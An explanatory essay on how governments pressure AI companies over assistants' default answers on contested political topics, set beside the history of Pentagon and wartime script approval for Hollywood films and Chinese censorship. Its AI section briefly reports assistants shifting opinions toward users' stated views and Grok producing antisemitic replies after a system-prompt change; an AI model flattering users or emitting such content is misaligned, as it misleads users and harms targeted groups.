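# Government leverage over the default narratives of commercial AI assistants

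## What is a default narrative, and how can a government press on it?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best-known ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Hundreds of millions of people now ask these assistants political questions, many of which have no answer that will satisfy everyone. The companies therefore decide, deliberately or by neglect, how their products handle topics such as abortion, immigration or the record of a sitting president. Governments have a stake in those answers, and several have started to press for different ones. This can be compared with an older arrangement in which the US Defense Department lends film studios ships, aircraft and bases in return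 for a say over the script.

An assistant's *default narrative* is what it says about a contested subject when the user has not asked for a particular slant. The term covers what the answer stresses, what it omits and whether the assistant answers at all. If a user types only "So should abortion be legal?", one assistant might reply that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases. Another might set out the arguments on each side and endorse neither. A third might say only that it does not take positions on the subject.

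Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, put this question to six systems. When the simulated user had revealed nothing about their politics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position 98 percent of the time, and its first answers averaged 6.8 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Google's Gemma never took a position, and Grok almost never did. Timoneda counts a balanced answer that endorses neither side as a refusal, though most users would notice the difference. Gemma first gave long accounts of both sides, and replied that the question has no objective answer only when the user pushed. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives separate scores for one-sided coverage, opinions the model presents as its own, and refusals without good reason. In a Washington Post test, summarized in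 The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent.

Assistants' silence on abortion is a policy, even if nobody wrote it down, because the same systems will give opinions on other subjects. Timoneda's control question was about pineapple on pizza. When users who had already stated a taste asked it, all six systems were willing to give opinions, and they shifted those opinions toward the user's. Some habits emerge from training without anyone intending them, and OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can teach a model behavior that conflicts with the company's own rules. A company that notices such a habit and ships the product anyway has decided to let it stand.

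A default shows up only when the question is neutral. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that all seven models in its main analysis shifted toward whatever political assumptions the question contained. The answer to "Our country is being invaded," one of OpenAI's test prompts, may show more about how the assistant handles anger than about its default on immigration. Answers can also depend on what the user has disclosed earlier. In Timoneda's conversations, Claude took a position in 35 percent of its abortion answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of those to everyone else.

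### Four places where a developer sets the answers

In *pre-training*, the model learns language and facts by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It also picks up the emphases of whoever wrote the most. The developer chooses and filters the documents. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could misuse the methods that make models safe, rates this stage as the most expensive to alter and the one where alterations have the deepest effect. A model can't repeat a fact that was missing from its training text unless someone supplies it later.

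*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. A freshly pre-trained model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this by training the model on examples of questions paired with good answers. They then have people (or, increasingly, other models) rank several answers to the same question, and train the model to produce answers like the highest-ranked ones. The raters follow written rules, which have to cover politics. Some developers publish a version of their rules, generally called a *model specification*. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) barred OpenAI's models from writing political messages that exploit the traits of a particular person or demographic group, but allowed them to write a persuasive speech for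 a general audience.

The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Rewriting it requires almost no work, and the changes apply at once, but their results can be hard to foresee. Ball and Hackemann recount that after xAI told Grok in 2025 to be more "politically incorrect," the assistant produced antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

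The *output filter* comes last. It is a separate program that checks a request or an answer and can block or replace it without changing what the model itself would say. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

Outsiders see only the reply that all four steps produce. Timoneda notes that developers disclose too little for an observer to tell which step produced a given answer. A published specification helps only partly, since OpenAI's describes the model and leaves out other layers of the product. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports the same difficulty in comparing countries, because a developer's home region affects the training text, the languages and the moderation rules together, and the three are hard to separate.

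### Five kinds of leverage

Governments rarely build the assistants their citizens use, so they work through the companies that do. *Government leverage* is any benefit a state can grant or withhold, or harm it can threaten, that gives a company a reason to change its product.

The bluntest form of pressure is a **legal command**, in which the state sets a rule about what assistants may say and punishes companies that break it. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that threatens national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. A company must follow such a rule to operate lawfully in the country, but the public can read the rule and, where courts are independent, contest it. Calvert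 (2026) makes this point about American law in *The JAWBONE Act*, where formal limits on speech are described as visible and open to prompt judicial review. The instructions for applying a law are harder to see. Chinese regulators reportedly require developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse.

A government can also attach a **purchase condition** to the AI models it buys. A July 2025 US executive order sets two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that federal agencies buy. A company can decline by giving up the sale, and the order leaves it free to sell the public something different. In the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025), DiResta, who studies online influence, asked if the order would lead developers to change the underlying model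 for everybody. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought probably not, because a special system prompt for the government is far cheaper than retraining. His argument is weaker where a company finds one product simpler to maintain than two. The public can read the order but sees much less of the talks in which a vendor and an agency settle what will satisfy it.

The film arrangement depends on **access to something only the state owns**. A studio that wants a real aircraft carrier has to deal with the navy, though it can always do without the ship or fake it. There are few parallels for assistants. The closest is entry to a national market, which a state controls even if it doesn't exactly own it. Any provider that wants Chinese users must accept China's censorship laws, and Ball and Hackemann point out that Google once censored its search results on those terms. Chinese developers have to obey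 these laws, while foreign ones can avoid them by giving up the market. The public can see whether a company has entered the market, but may not be able to see what it changed to do so.

Officials with no suitable law or contract can still make a **threat of investigation or exclusion**. Their methods include taking away valuable benefits, threatening or opening investigations, and criticizing a business in public, according to Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026). *Jawboning* is the usual American word for informal pressure to change a private company's speech when no law or order requires the change. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to AI companies about chatbots that had ranked Donald Trump unfavorably. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes Lakier's objection that a state's power to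 enforce consumer protection law does not entitle it to use the threat of enforcement this way. A company may ignore such a letter, but it can't know how serious the consequences will be. FIRE, an American free-speech group, acknowledges that Missouri filed no lawsuit but says the threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on the company to revise its outputs. FIRE is inferring this, since a threat can alarm a company's lawyers without changing any of the chatbot's answers. Bailey's letter became public, but a threat made by phone might have stayed private.

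These categories overlap. The Spokesman-Review quoted Lakier in July 2025 as saying that withholding federal money over a chatbot's outputs "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning." If so, the purchase condition would also be a form of threat.

**Control of the information a model learns from** works differently, because the state need not approach the company. A government that dominates the media in its language also supplies much of the text that a model is trained on in that language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese portion of a large public training collection and found 3.1 million documents, 1.64 percent of the total, that overlapped heavily with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12 percent of those documents came from a known government or news site. A developer that tries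 to filter out such material must first recognize it, and users cannot tell from an answer where its phrasing came from. This stretches the definition of leverage, since the company receives no offer or threat, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. It belongs on the list because a state that noticed the effect could start to exploit it.

### Compliance before anyone asks

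*Anticipatory compliance* is a change a company makes to avoid pressure it expects, before anyone has requested it. Ball and Hackemann describe one version, which they call "preemptive obedience", in which a provider may apply the strictest country's rules to all its users because tuning a separate model for each region is expensive. FIRE warns of another, in which developers suppress lawful answers to avoid legal risk under new AI laws. Both are plausible arguments about incentives, not documented cases.

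Documented cases are scarce because when a company acts on its own forecast of what officials will do, there is no official demand for a court to review or a public records request to turn up. By contrast, a command leaves a statute, a purchase leaves a contract, and a threat sometimes leaves a letter. Inside the company, the change may look like routine work, such as a revised guideline for raters or a project to reduce bias. Employees may honestly describe it that way, because the same edit can both please customers and keep regulators away.

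OpenAI's work on political bias shows how hard it is to trace a government's influence. The federal order came in July 2025. In October, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for political bias than their predecessors on a test it designed itself. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported the announcement with the order as background. OpenAI credits a months-long effort to make its published principles measurable. The dates alone don't show whether the order hastened the work, shaped the announcement, or had nothing to do with either.

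### Three claims that need separate proof

Anyone who says that a government changed an assistant's answers is claiming that officials applied pressure, that the model changed, and that the pressure caused the change.

Pressure is usually the easiest to establish, because orders, contracts and letters can document it. A reader should check these documents to see whether officials wanted the assistant to give a different answer or wanted something else from the company, such as access to its technology.

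Showing that a model changed requires asking it the same neutral questions repeatedly, before and after. Few people were doing this in advance, but Fortune (2025) described one project in which Sarah Cen and colleagues put 12,000 election-related questions to a dozen leading models almost every day during the 2024 US presidential campaign and collected more than 16 million responses. Averages can hide a change. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion while still accommodating conservatives, which left its average position flat. There may also be no change to explain. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and concluded that, except for Grok, they had not changed significantly in response to shifting politics in Washington.

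Grok also shows why a change in an assistant's answers is not enough to prove that a government caused it. Grok's answers did change, but its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly promised to "fix" ones he disagreed with, which is enough to explain the change without any government involvement. Better evidence would be an internal message that ties an edit to an official's demand, or a change that appears only in the products and countries under pressure. Courts have found this link hard to establish even for social media, where a deleted post is a definite event. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case about federal pressure on platforms, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not shown a clear enough connection between that pressure and their deleted posts. FIRE argues that users in that position cannot find out whether officials intervened, because only the government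 and the platforms know.

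## How does a military get a say over a film script?

The US military reads a film's script before it agrees to help the studio. Officials have written down the terms of this exchange, so outsiders can follow it much more closely than they can follow pressure on an AI company. In an earlier, wartime version of the procedure, the government's main leverage was its control over whether a studio could sell its film abroad.

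### Wartime advice, backed by export licenses

In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of War Information (OWI), a propaganda agency, and assigned it to work with the film industry. Its Bureau of Motion Pictures could not ban films. In *Regulating the Screen*, the historian Koppes nevertheless calls the OWI's work the most systematic government effort to regulate the content of any American popular medium.

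The bureau started with a 42-page manual, which it issued to the studios in July 1942. Everyone involved in a production was to ask first, "Will this picture help win the war?" The bureau wanted films to present the war as a struggle between freedom and fascism, and the enemy as a set of rulers and their ideology, not the German, Italian or Japanese people. Warner Bros. circulated the manual widely, while Paramount's conservative management was wary of it.

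Reviewing finished films was nearly useless. *Little Tokyo, U.S.A.*, a low-budget thriller from 20th Century-Fox, portrayed everyone of Japanese descent in the United States as disloyal, and it appalled reviewers at the Office of War Information (OWI). But the army had helped to make it, and the Office of Censorship, a separate wartime agency, had given it an export license. Fox made a few changes and kept the story. The OWI's staff concluded that they needed to see screenplays before shooting began.

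Their first attempts to do so went badly. Nelson Poynter, the bureau's representative in Hollywood, infuriated Paramount by writing several pages of suggested dialogue for its film about nurses. Then, on December 9, 1942, the bureau's head, Lowell Mellett, told the studios that "it would be advisable" to submit their screenplays for early appraisal. After an outcry about censorship, the OWI's director called submission "purely voluntary." Koppes thinks the studios were defending their control of production rather than free speech, since they had long put up with censorship by state boards, foreign governments and the industry's own Production Code Administration. In the spring of 1943, partly because of Hollywood's complaints, Congress cut the budget of the OWI's domestic branch to about a tenth of its original size.

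The cut left the OWI with more influence over films. Its overseas branch now dealt with the studios, and Ulric Bell, an official there, persuaded the Office of Censorship, which could block a film's export, to follow the OWI's recommendations on almost every picture. A studio could still make any film it liked and show it in the United States, but without an export license the film would earn nothing abroad. The *Motion Picture Herald*, a trade paper, observed that nobody had yet argued for making a film that couldn't be exported. The OWI also chose which films to show in the countries that Allied armies liberated, so studios that cooperated could gain new markets.

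Between September 1943 and August 1944, by the bureau's own count, studios changed their screenplays in 71 percent of the cases where it made suggestions or objections. That figure counts minor and major changes alike, and studios sometimes resisted. MGM submitted eighty pages of script changes for *The White Cliffs of Dover* but kept the film's affectionate view of the English aristocracy, and in 1944 the OWI barred it from the British market. The OWI also wanted *Casablanca* to end with Humphrey Bogart giving a speech about the Four Freedoms, Roosevelt's statement of war aims. Warner Bros. kept its own ending, and the OWI approved the film for export everywhere except North Africa. President Harry Truman abolished the agency at the end of August 1945.

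### From script to signed agreement

The military's own partnership with Hollywood began before the OWI was created and continued after it closed. The Lever, an American investigative news outlet, dates the partnership to 1927, when the military supplied soldiers, pilots and planes for *Wings*.

Two documents titled *DoD Assistance to Non-Government, Entertainment-Oriented Media Productions* now set out the process. One is a 2015 internal instruction from the Department of Defense, number 5410.16. The other is a June 2026 final rule in the Federal Register, which amends the matching public regulation (part 238 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations) and includes new templates for the agreements that studios sign.

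Military help is attractive partly because it is cheap. Studios pay for extra expenses such as fuel, maintenance and civilian overtime, but they ordinarily pay no rent, and they pay nothing for flying hours that also count as legitimate training. According to The Lever, the studio behind *Top Gun: Maverick* paid $11,000 an hour for fighter jets that cost more than $60 million each. The instruction lets the department lend equipment when similar civilian equipment is not reasonably available, so a studio that qualifies has few easy alternatives.

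Officials can influence a script before anyone applies for military support. While a writer is still working, the military services may answer research questions, arrange interviews with experts and suggest ways to make the script eligible, but they may not promise support at this stage.

To make a formal request, a producer sends a completed script and a list of the help wanted. Documentary makers, who have no script, send an outline. The makers of a fictional film must also have a distribution deal and show that they can afford to finish the film. The Department of Defense has released its file on the science fiction film *The Tomorrow War*, which includes the request its producers made in November 2019. The producers asked to film a C-130 transport plane and a hangar at an air base in Georgia, described the plot in two sentences and sent the script separately.

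Each service that appears in the script takes part in the review. The department may help a production when doing so benefits the department or is in the best interest of the nation. To judge the national interest, officials consider whether the production gives a "reasonably realistic" picture of the military, is likely to add to public understanding of it, or may help recruiting and retention. These criteria leave officials a good deal of discretion. A film need not meet all of them, and "reasonably realistic" must be a fairly loose standard, because *The Tomorrow War*, in which soldiers from the past are sent to fight aliens, passed.

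If reviewers find a problem, the Pentagon's public affairs office can suggest changes that "might resolve problems that would prevent DoD assistance." The bargaining over the script happens at this stage. No official orders the studio to rewrite anything, but the studio learns which scenes could keep it from getting military help such as aircraft. The head of the office, the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Public Affairs, then decides whether to provide assistance. The office may approve help for only part of a project, and if it refuses, it must explain why in a letter to the producer.

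Review can begin even earlier in television. The officer who works with a series is supposed to stay in close touch with its writers as they outline episodes, and producers should submit every story idea they want to develop. A television writer may therefore hear an official's opinion before writing the script, whereas a film studio usually submits a finished one.

Once the department approves a request, it and the studio sign a *production assistance agreement*. The department must not provide material help until both have signed. Under its terms, the agreement is not to be construed as "a contract" or any other kind of procurement agreement. The department promises only "reasonable efforts," and it can pull out for a national emergency without owing the studio anything.

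Each agreement ties approval to a particular version of the script. For *The Tomorrow War*, it was the draft of November 10, 2019. The Department of Defense's *Production Assistance Agreement* with Paramount for the seventh *Mission: Impossible* film specifies the script of November 8, 2020, together with "revisions coordinated through" the Pentagon's public affairs office. That phrase doesn't show what the revisions were, or whether an official or a screenwriter came up with them.

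### On the set and in the editing room

After signing, a studio "must obtain, in advance, DoD concurrence" before altering how the film depicts the military, in picture or sound. The *Tomorrow War* and *Mission: Impossible* agreements apply this only to "material changes," a limit that the department's 2015 and 2026 templates don't include. The clause doesn't cover scenes with no military content, so the studio can rewrite a love story or a car chase without approval.

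A project officer, who may be a civilian, enforces the agreement. The officer or a designated stand-in attends the set on every day that the production portrays the US military. The studio supplies earphones so the officer can hear "military-themed dialogue" during filming. The officer also checks uniforms, medals and haircuts, and actors playing service members must meet the military's standards for age, weight and grooming. The officer can approve small departures from the script but must refer anything larger to the Pentagon. The studio pays for the officer's travel, hotel and car, and provides a trailer.

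The studio must then show the department a rough cut while there is still time to change it. Officials check that the military scenes match the agreed script, that nothing reveals sensitive information and that the film respects the privacy of service members. If they find a problem, the studio "will remove the material from the production." The studio may therefore have to cut even a harmless scene if it departs from the agreed script. It also screens the finished film for the department before the public sees it, and thanks the department in the closing credits.

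Some filmmakers have kept more control. Red Rock Films signed a *Documentary Production Assistance Agreement* with the Department of Defense in 2016 for a program about an aircraft carrier. The company accepted the usual rule on changes and agreed to show a rough cut, but it didn't promise to remove whatever officials objected to, and the agreement made its decisions about its own recordings "final." The 2026 template for documentaries includes the promise to remove material and omits the sentence about final decisions. The terms a particular filmmaker accepted may therefore differ from those in the templates.

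### What a studio risks by breaking the agreement

If the project officer believes a studio has broken the terms, the officer sends a written notice, and the studio has 72 hours to fix the problem. The department may suspend its help during that time, and may withdraw it for good if the studio doesn't comply. The studio can appeal only to the department's own official in charge of entertainment media.

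Under the 2026 template, the main penalty for changing a scene without permission is the loss of military help. There is no fine. Losing that help is most serious in the middle of filming, when a missing ship could leave a studio with an unfinished battle scene, and matters much less once filming ends. The 2015 template listed no penalty beyond the loss of military resources.

More recent agreements give the department leverage over the studio after filming. The 2019 and 2020 film agreements and the 2026 templates let it revoke the general release, its permission for the studio to use footage of service members, equipment and property. They also include a warning that the department may deny future requests, which would hurt a studio that regularly makes war films far more than one that needs a helicopter once. But in a 2020 addendum covering extra footage of F-22 fighters for *The Tomorrow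 War*, the department gave up any right to sue over how the studio used that footage.

Under its agreement with the Pentagon, a studio needs permission to change a military scene even if the new version is accurate. That gives the department more power than Glen Roberts, who runs its entertainment media office, suggests. "I don't change scripts," he told The Lever, describing the office's work as a "correction for the record." He said that it looks for "security, accuracy, policy and propriety." Roger Stahl, a communication scholar who has studied thousands of released documents, says the changes go much further. The agreements alone don't show what officials have done with individual scripts.

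### How many productions need the Pentagon?

The department receives about 200 requests a year, according to the Federal Register notice, and supports about 100 projects. On average, only seven of those are feature films, and most of the rest are documentaries and other unscripted programs. But a single feature can have a huge audience. The producers of *The Tomorrow War* forecast "tens of millions" of viewers.

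Roberts gave The Lever a higher total of 140 to 160 projects a year, but he may have been counting everything his office worked on, including productions that never received help. Some requests may have gone unsupported because the equipment was unavailable or the producer dropped the project, so the difference between 200 requests and 100 supported projects doesn't show how many films officials turned down for their politics.

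The department also estimates that its staff spend 45 minutes reviewing each request. This presumably covers an initial look at the paperwork, because reading a feature script can easily take longer, even before anyone discusses changes.

### China's price for admission

Foreign governments can also bargain with studios, usually by controlling access to an audience. Hollywood accepted such bargains well before the Second World War. When MGM bought *Idiot's Delight*, an antifascist play that had offended Mussolini's government, the head of the Production Code Administration demanded changes to satisfy the Italian consul in Los Angeles, then took the script to Rome in 1938 and came back with the regime's approval. Germany and Italy lost this leverage when they shut the studios out of their markets in 1940, and Koppes observes that studios then became bolder about antifascist films.

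China today gives foreign studios access to its market in return for cuts to their films. The country admits roughly 34 foreign films a year, The Lever reports, and under a 2012 agreement the studios receive 25 percent of ticket sales. American studios earned nearly $840 million from Chinese cinemas in 2019. Stanley Rosen, a scholar of Chinese politics, told The Lever that the censors ask for cuts to films they are willing to admit once altered.

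The Chinese release of the 2022 children's film *Minions: The Rise of Gru*, for example, has a new ending in which crime leads to capture and Gru, the villainous hero, turns to a better life. The Lever lists this among the changes that Chinese censorship has produced, but it doesn't describe the demand or name the official who made it. Anyone can confirm the change by comparing the two versions, but it is much harder to find out who first proposed it.

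Studios often have to guess what Chinese officials will accept. In 2016 China published a list of forbidden subjects, including gambling, drug use and challenges to its territorial claims. Two years later the Communist Party's propaganda department took over film regulation, and PEN America, a free-expression group, says that studios now rely on "rumor and innuendo" to learn where the limits are. This gives studios a strong reason to cut more than anyone has asked them to. By contrast, the Pentagon publishes its criteria, even if they are loose, and must explain a refusal.

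Roberts calls the comparison with China unfair, because his office does not tell studios what to put in a film. Refusing the Pentagon also does less damage to a studio, which loses equipment and locations but can still show its film to everyone. If it refuses China, it loses a whole national audience, and perhaps more, since Disney and the owner of Universal both operate theme parks there. But a studio can confine China's changes to the Chinese version, as happened with *Minions*, while the Pentagon's terms usually shape the only version that exists.

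China's influence over Hollywood may be weakening as Chinese audiences turn to Chinese films. American studios made seven of China's ten most popular films in 2012, but none in 2020 or 2023.

### A condition aimed at another government's condition

American politicians became alarmed about this arrangement when a trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick* appeared in China without the Taiwanese flag patch on the hero's jacket. The filmmakers had also used US Navy jets, so both governments had something to offer the same production. Congress responded with section 1257 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which bars the Defense Department from knowingly supporting an entertainment project that has complied, or is likely to comply, with certain Chinese censorship demands. The ban covers demands by the Chinese government, the Communist Party or a body under their direction for material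 changes that advance China's national interest.

The June 2026 rule, in force since July 9, makes this a formal procedure. A producer who wants help must now certify that the project has not complied with such a demand and isn't likely to. The company repeats this in the agreement, to the best of its knowledge, and the statement also covers the project's distributors, parent companies and other affiliates. If the company later learns of a demand, it must immediately report the terms in writing. The project officer assesses the risk using the company's statements and any "verifiable information" from other sources, and the department can refuse or end its support as a result. The government's guidance on buying AI models raises a similar question about foreign rules.

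The department expects the rule to have little effect on most applicants, and estimates that requests will fall only from 200 to 195 a year. The rule is most likely to affect big-budget features, because their makers often want the option of a Chinese release. Every film shown publicly in China needs a permit from regulators, and the Federal Register notice cites press reports that censorship is pervasive. A studio that plans to seek a permit may find it hard to promise that it won't accept cuts, particularly if it can't predict what the censors will want. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, lobbied against the policy. The Lever cites a report in the trade publication Deadline that studios feared the policy would reduce exports further.

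Only five people or groups commented on the draft rule, and all of them broadly supported it. But one warned that the department would have too much discretion and could create a "content-based restriction" that deterred any film favorable to China, which the commenter feared might contribute to anti-Chinese racism. The commenter also asked how officials would decide that a studio was "likely" to give in to Chinese demands, and proposed a simpler rule under which a studio would promise not to comply with them and would have to repay the department for its help if it broke the promise.

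The department changed nothing, replying that approval depends on several requirements, including the producer's certification and the older tests of realism, public understanding and recruiting. This answers only part of the objection. On paper, a film that flatters China without any Chinese demand is still eligible, so the rule does not ban a point of view. But the department listed the evidence officials should consider without explaining how much of it makes compliance "likely," so a cautious producer might avoid Chinese subjects altogether. The department had less freedom to adopt the proposed alternative, a refund after the fact, because Congress had already told it to refuse projects that were likely to comply.

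## What did script approval change?

The Pentagon's film office kept a database of productions, with short notes on what the producers asked for and how officials responded. The website Age of Transformation has posted a copy. Many notes describe only a day's filming beside a parked aircraft, but some record officials negotiating changes to the plot.

### Scripts that changed, and films that did without

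In *The Core* (2003), scientists try to restart the Earth's core after a secret American weapon has stopped it. Officials wanted to avoid the impression that the United States had built such a machine "without any particular reason." After fairly long negotiations, they and the filmmakers agreed that, in the story, an adversary would already have the machine and the Americans would build theirs as a deterrent. The studio got to film aboard a navy ship for several days. The change gave the fictional government a better motive, but it can't have corrected a factual error, since no such machine exists.

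*Tears of the Sun* (2003), about a team of Navy SEALs on a rescue mission, also went through long negotiations. Officials mostly wanted the SEALs to behave more realistically, but also wanted the film not to show the US government as "complicit in nasty conspiracies overseas." The studio got navy helicopters in Hawaii and shots of SEALs parachuting. Other negotiations affected how much of the military appeared on screen. The makers of *The Jackal* (1997) turned an FBI sniper into a Marine. Officials thought the military scenes in *Contact* (1997) were silly and negotiated to make nearly all the military roles civilian.

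In these cases, a single note links the negotiation to the change and to the help that followed. That is strong evidence of causation, though the notes summarize the changes from the officials' point of view and don't include the scripts.

The makers of *Crimson Tide* (1995), in which officers fight for control of a nuclear submarine, told the office by phone that they would not replace the armed mutiny with a verbal dispute, and they made the film without the navy's help. The army rejected *Platoon* (1986), objecting to its "highly unfavorable depiction of the American soldier." The film won the Academy Awards for best picture and best director. Officials also declined to support *Independence Day* (1996), partly because they thought the armed forces looked too weak against the aliens. They never sent a formal refusal, and the filmmakers went ahead without their support.

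*Terminator 3* (2003) is harder to classify. The office approved one day of filming at an air base after minor script changes, then withdrew when the director rewrote a kindly Air Force general as a negative character. The general is kindly again in the finished film, so the department got the portrayal it had approved without lending anything, but the database doesn't record why the director changed his mind.

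Critics often cite *Windtalkers* (2002), about Navajo code talkers in the Second World War, as a film the military altered. The database records about four weeks of approved filming in Hawaii and mentions no script changes. Officials may not have written them down, since many entries are brief and some refer to files that no longer exist.

Roger Stahl found other changes in the more than 30,000 documents he reviewed. The Lever reports that he found the military had persuaded the makers of *Godzilla* (2014) to remove a reference to the bombing of Hiroshima. An early script of *Whiskey Tango Foxtrot* (2016) included a scene, taken from a nonfiction book, in which a US military vehicle plowed into Afghan civilians. In the revised version, the vehicle belonged to a non-governmental organization. Glen Roberts of the Pentagon's film office said he was unaware of the changes. If Stahl's account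 is right, the *Whiskey Tango Foxtrot* revision made the film less faithful to its source, which is hard to reconcile with Roberts's description of his work as correcting the record.

### How the files became public

Outside researchers preserved and published many of these records. Many older files survive in a collection at Georgetown University associated with Lawrence Suid, a historian of war films. According to the database, the department's original file on *Apocalypse Now* has disappeared, but Georgetown has a complete copy. The journalist David Robb used military files for his 2004 book *Operation Hollywood*, which brought the subject to a wider audience.

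Tom Secker, a British writer, has requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. *Hollywood Pledges Allegiance to the Dollar* (Elder, 2018) reports that in July 2015 the army sent him a 1,400-page list of films and television shows from 2010 to 2015. Secker and the academic Matthew Alford used such records in their 2017 book *National Security Cinema*. *Pentagon Documents Reveal How the DOD Bullies Movie and TV Producers* (Secker, 2021) describes internal reports that the Pentagon's central film office later released, covering about two years of its work.

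Requests for Pentagon records can take years. Crecente's *Military assistance in creation of entertainment* contains emails about a request for every production assistance agreement from the previous 25 years. The Pentagon logged the request in October 2016, when it had 1,952 others open. It estimated completion by December 2017, then by June 2018, and later sought another date.

The Lever cites an outside estimate, based on these records, that the department has "intervened" in more than 2,500 productions, but that word covers very different amounts of influence. The records often list television episodes separately, so the naval legal drama *JAG* accounts for dozens of entries, many of them for a day or two of routine filming. They also include *Last Action Hero* (1993), whose makers wanted to put a promotional balloon on a recruiting station in Times Square. Some films appear twice, and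 others appear even though their makers never asked for help. The total therefore gives a sense of how often the military and the entertainment industry deal with each other, but not of how many scripts officials changed.

### Did *Top Gun* fill the navy's ranks?

Newspapers and social media posts have often repeated that *Top Gun* (1986) raised navy recruitment by 500 percent. AAP FactCheck, an Australian fact-checking service, traced the figure to page 182 of Robb's book. Robb had claimed only that recruitment of young men who wanted to be naval aviators rose by that much "according to the navy," and he gave no reference.

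Official figures rule out the broader version of the claim. The navy enlisted 87,593 people in the year ending September 1985 and 94,878 in the next, an increase of 8.3 percent. Enlistment then fell by 2.1 percent. The film opened in May 1986, more than halfway through the year of the increase. The number of trained naval aviators rose by only 14 percent between 1985 and 1989. AAP FactCheck found no figures for applications to become a naval aviator, so interest among would-be pilots may still have jumped.

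In the Los Angeles Times' *'Top Gun' Boosting Service Sign-Ups* (1986), a recruiting officer said that calls about the aviation program had doubled in Phoenix and that about 90 percent of applicants there had seen the film. She had seen no appreciable increase in San Diego. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence of the film's influence, because young people who dream of flying jets would probably have gone to see *Top Gun* anyway. The navy could have gathered better evidence from the recruiters it put at tables outside some cinemas, but it didn't track the results.

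A newer claim is that *Captain Marvel* (2019), a superhero film made with Air Force help, led to a spike in female applicants to the Air Force Academy. Inkstick reports this but gives no numbers. The Pentagon seems to believe that entertainment helps recruiting. Mirrlees (2025) says in *Militarization of Movies and TV* that in 2023 the Pentagon paid for military-friendly messages in *The Price Is Right* and other television shows, partly to persuade young people to enlist. Roberts calls recruitment a "great byproduct" of his office's work, but not its purpose.

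### What experiments have found

Kaye Sweetser, a professor of public relations, ran an experiment with military public affairs officers who were studying for master's degrees. They randomly assigned viewers to three groups, according to her summary for the Institute for Public Relations. Eighty people watched a long clip from *The Last Ship*, a series made with navy help and script advice. Another 84 watched *Last Resort*, a submarine drama made without the navy, and 76 watched something unrelated. The researchers then compared how the groups saw their relationship with the navy.

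Sweetser found an "early indication" that navy-supported entertainment could affect some parts of this relationship, but hesitated to say that it strengthened the relationship. The independent drama brought no improvement. The two series had different plots, characters and actors, so even a large difference between their effects would have been hard to interpret. To isolate the effect of script approval, researchers would need to show people the same story before and after officials changed it.

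During the Second World War, researchers tested the *Why We Fight* films, which the US Army made to explain the war to its soldiers. The Social Science Research Council reports that, in controlled comparisons, the films greatly increased factual knowledge but had smaller effects on opinions and little or no effect on motivation. The army completely controlled these films and still failed to motivate soldiers with them, which is a reason to doubt that a few script changes would do much to motivate civilians. But years of exciting fiction may work differently from a single documentary.

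One historical study, *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023), did find that screenings of *The Birth of a Nation* increased military enlistment and made public discourse more patriotic. The hugely popular 1915 film presented a racist version of the Civil War and its aftermath. The Pentagon's database counts it as an assisted film because the military academy at West Point supplied historical information and cannons, but that doesn't mean the army shaped the story. The study is evidence that a film can influence enlistment, but it can't show that military script changes do.

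### Is voluntary help a form of censorship?

Phil Strub, who ran the Pentagon's film office for many years, and other defenders of the system argue that studios can make films without military help, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund a hostile portrait of their own armed forces. *Platoon* and *Crimson Tide*, both made without that help, support the first argument. Officials also don't always insist on flattery. They supported *Perfect Crime*, a television film about a real Marine whom the database calls "evil," because it portrayed other Marines and a navy investigator fairly.

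The argument about taxpayers is weaker. Taxpayers also own the ships and aircraft, and a department that lends them mainly to films it likes uses public property to subsidize one view of itself. Defenders can reply that the department only insists on accuracy, but its record on that is mixed. The navy resisted helping with *The Caine Mutiny* (1954) on the grounds that it had never had a mutiny, a claim the database marks as "not accurate." The navy relented after the filmmakers made the ship's captain more sympathetic. In 1986 the department gave only stock footage to a television film about Admiral James Stockdale, a former prisoner of war. Stockdale denied that North Vietnamese ships had attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, an incident that helped bring the United States into the Vietnam War. Officials objected that his account was contrary to official policy.

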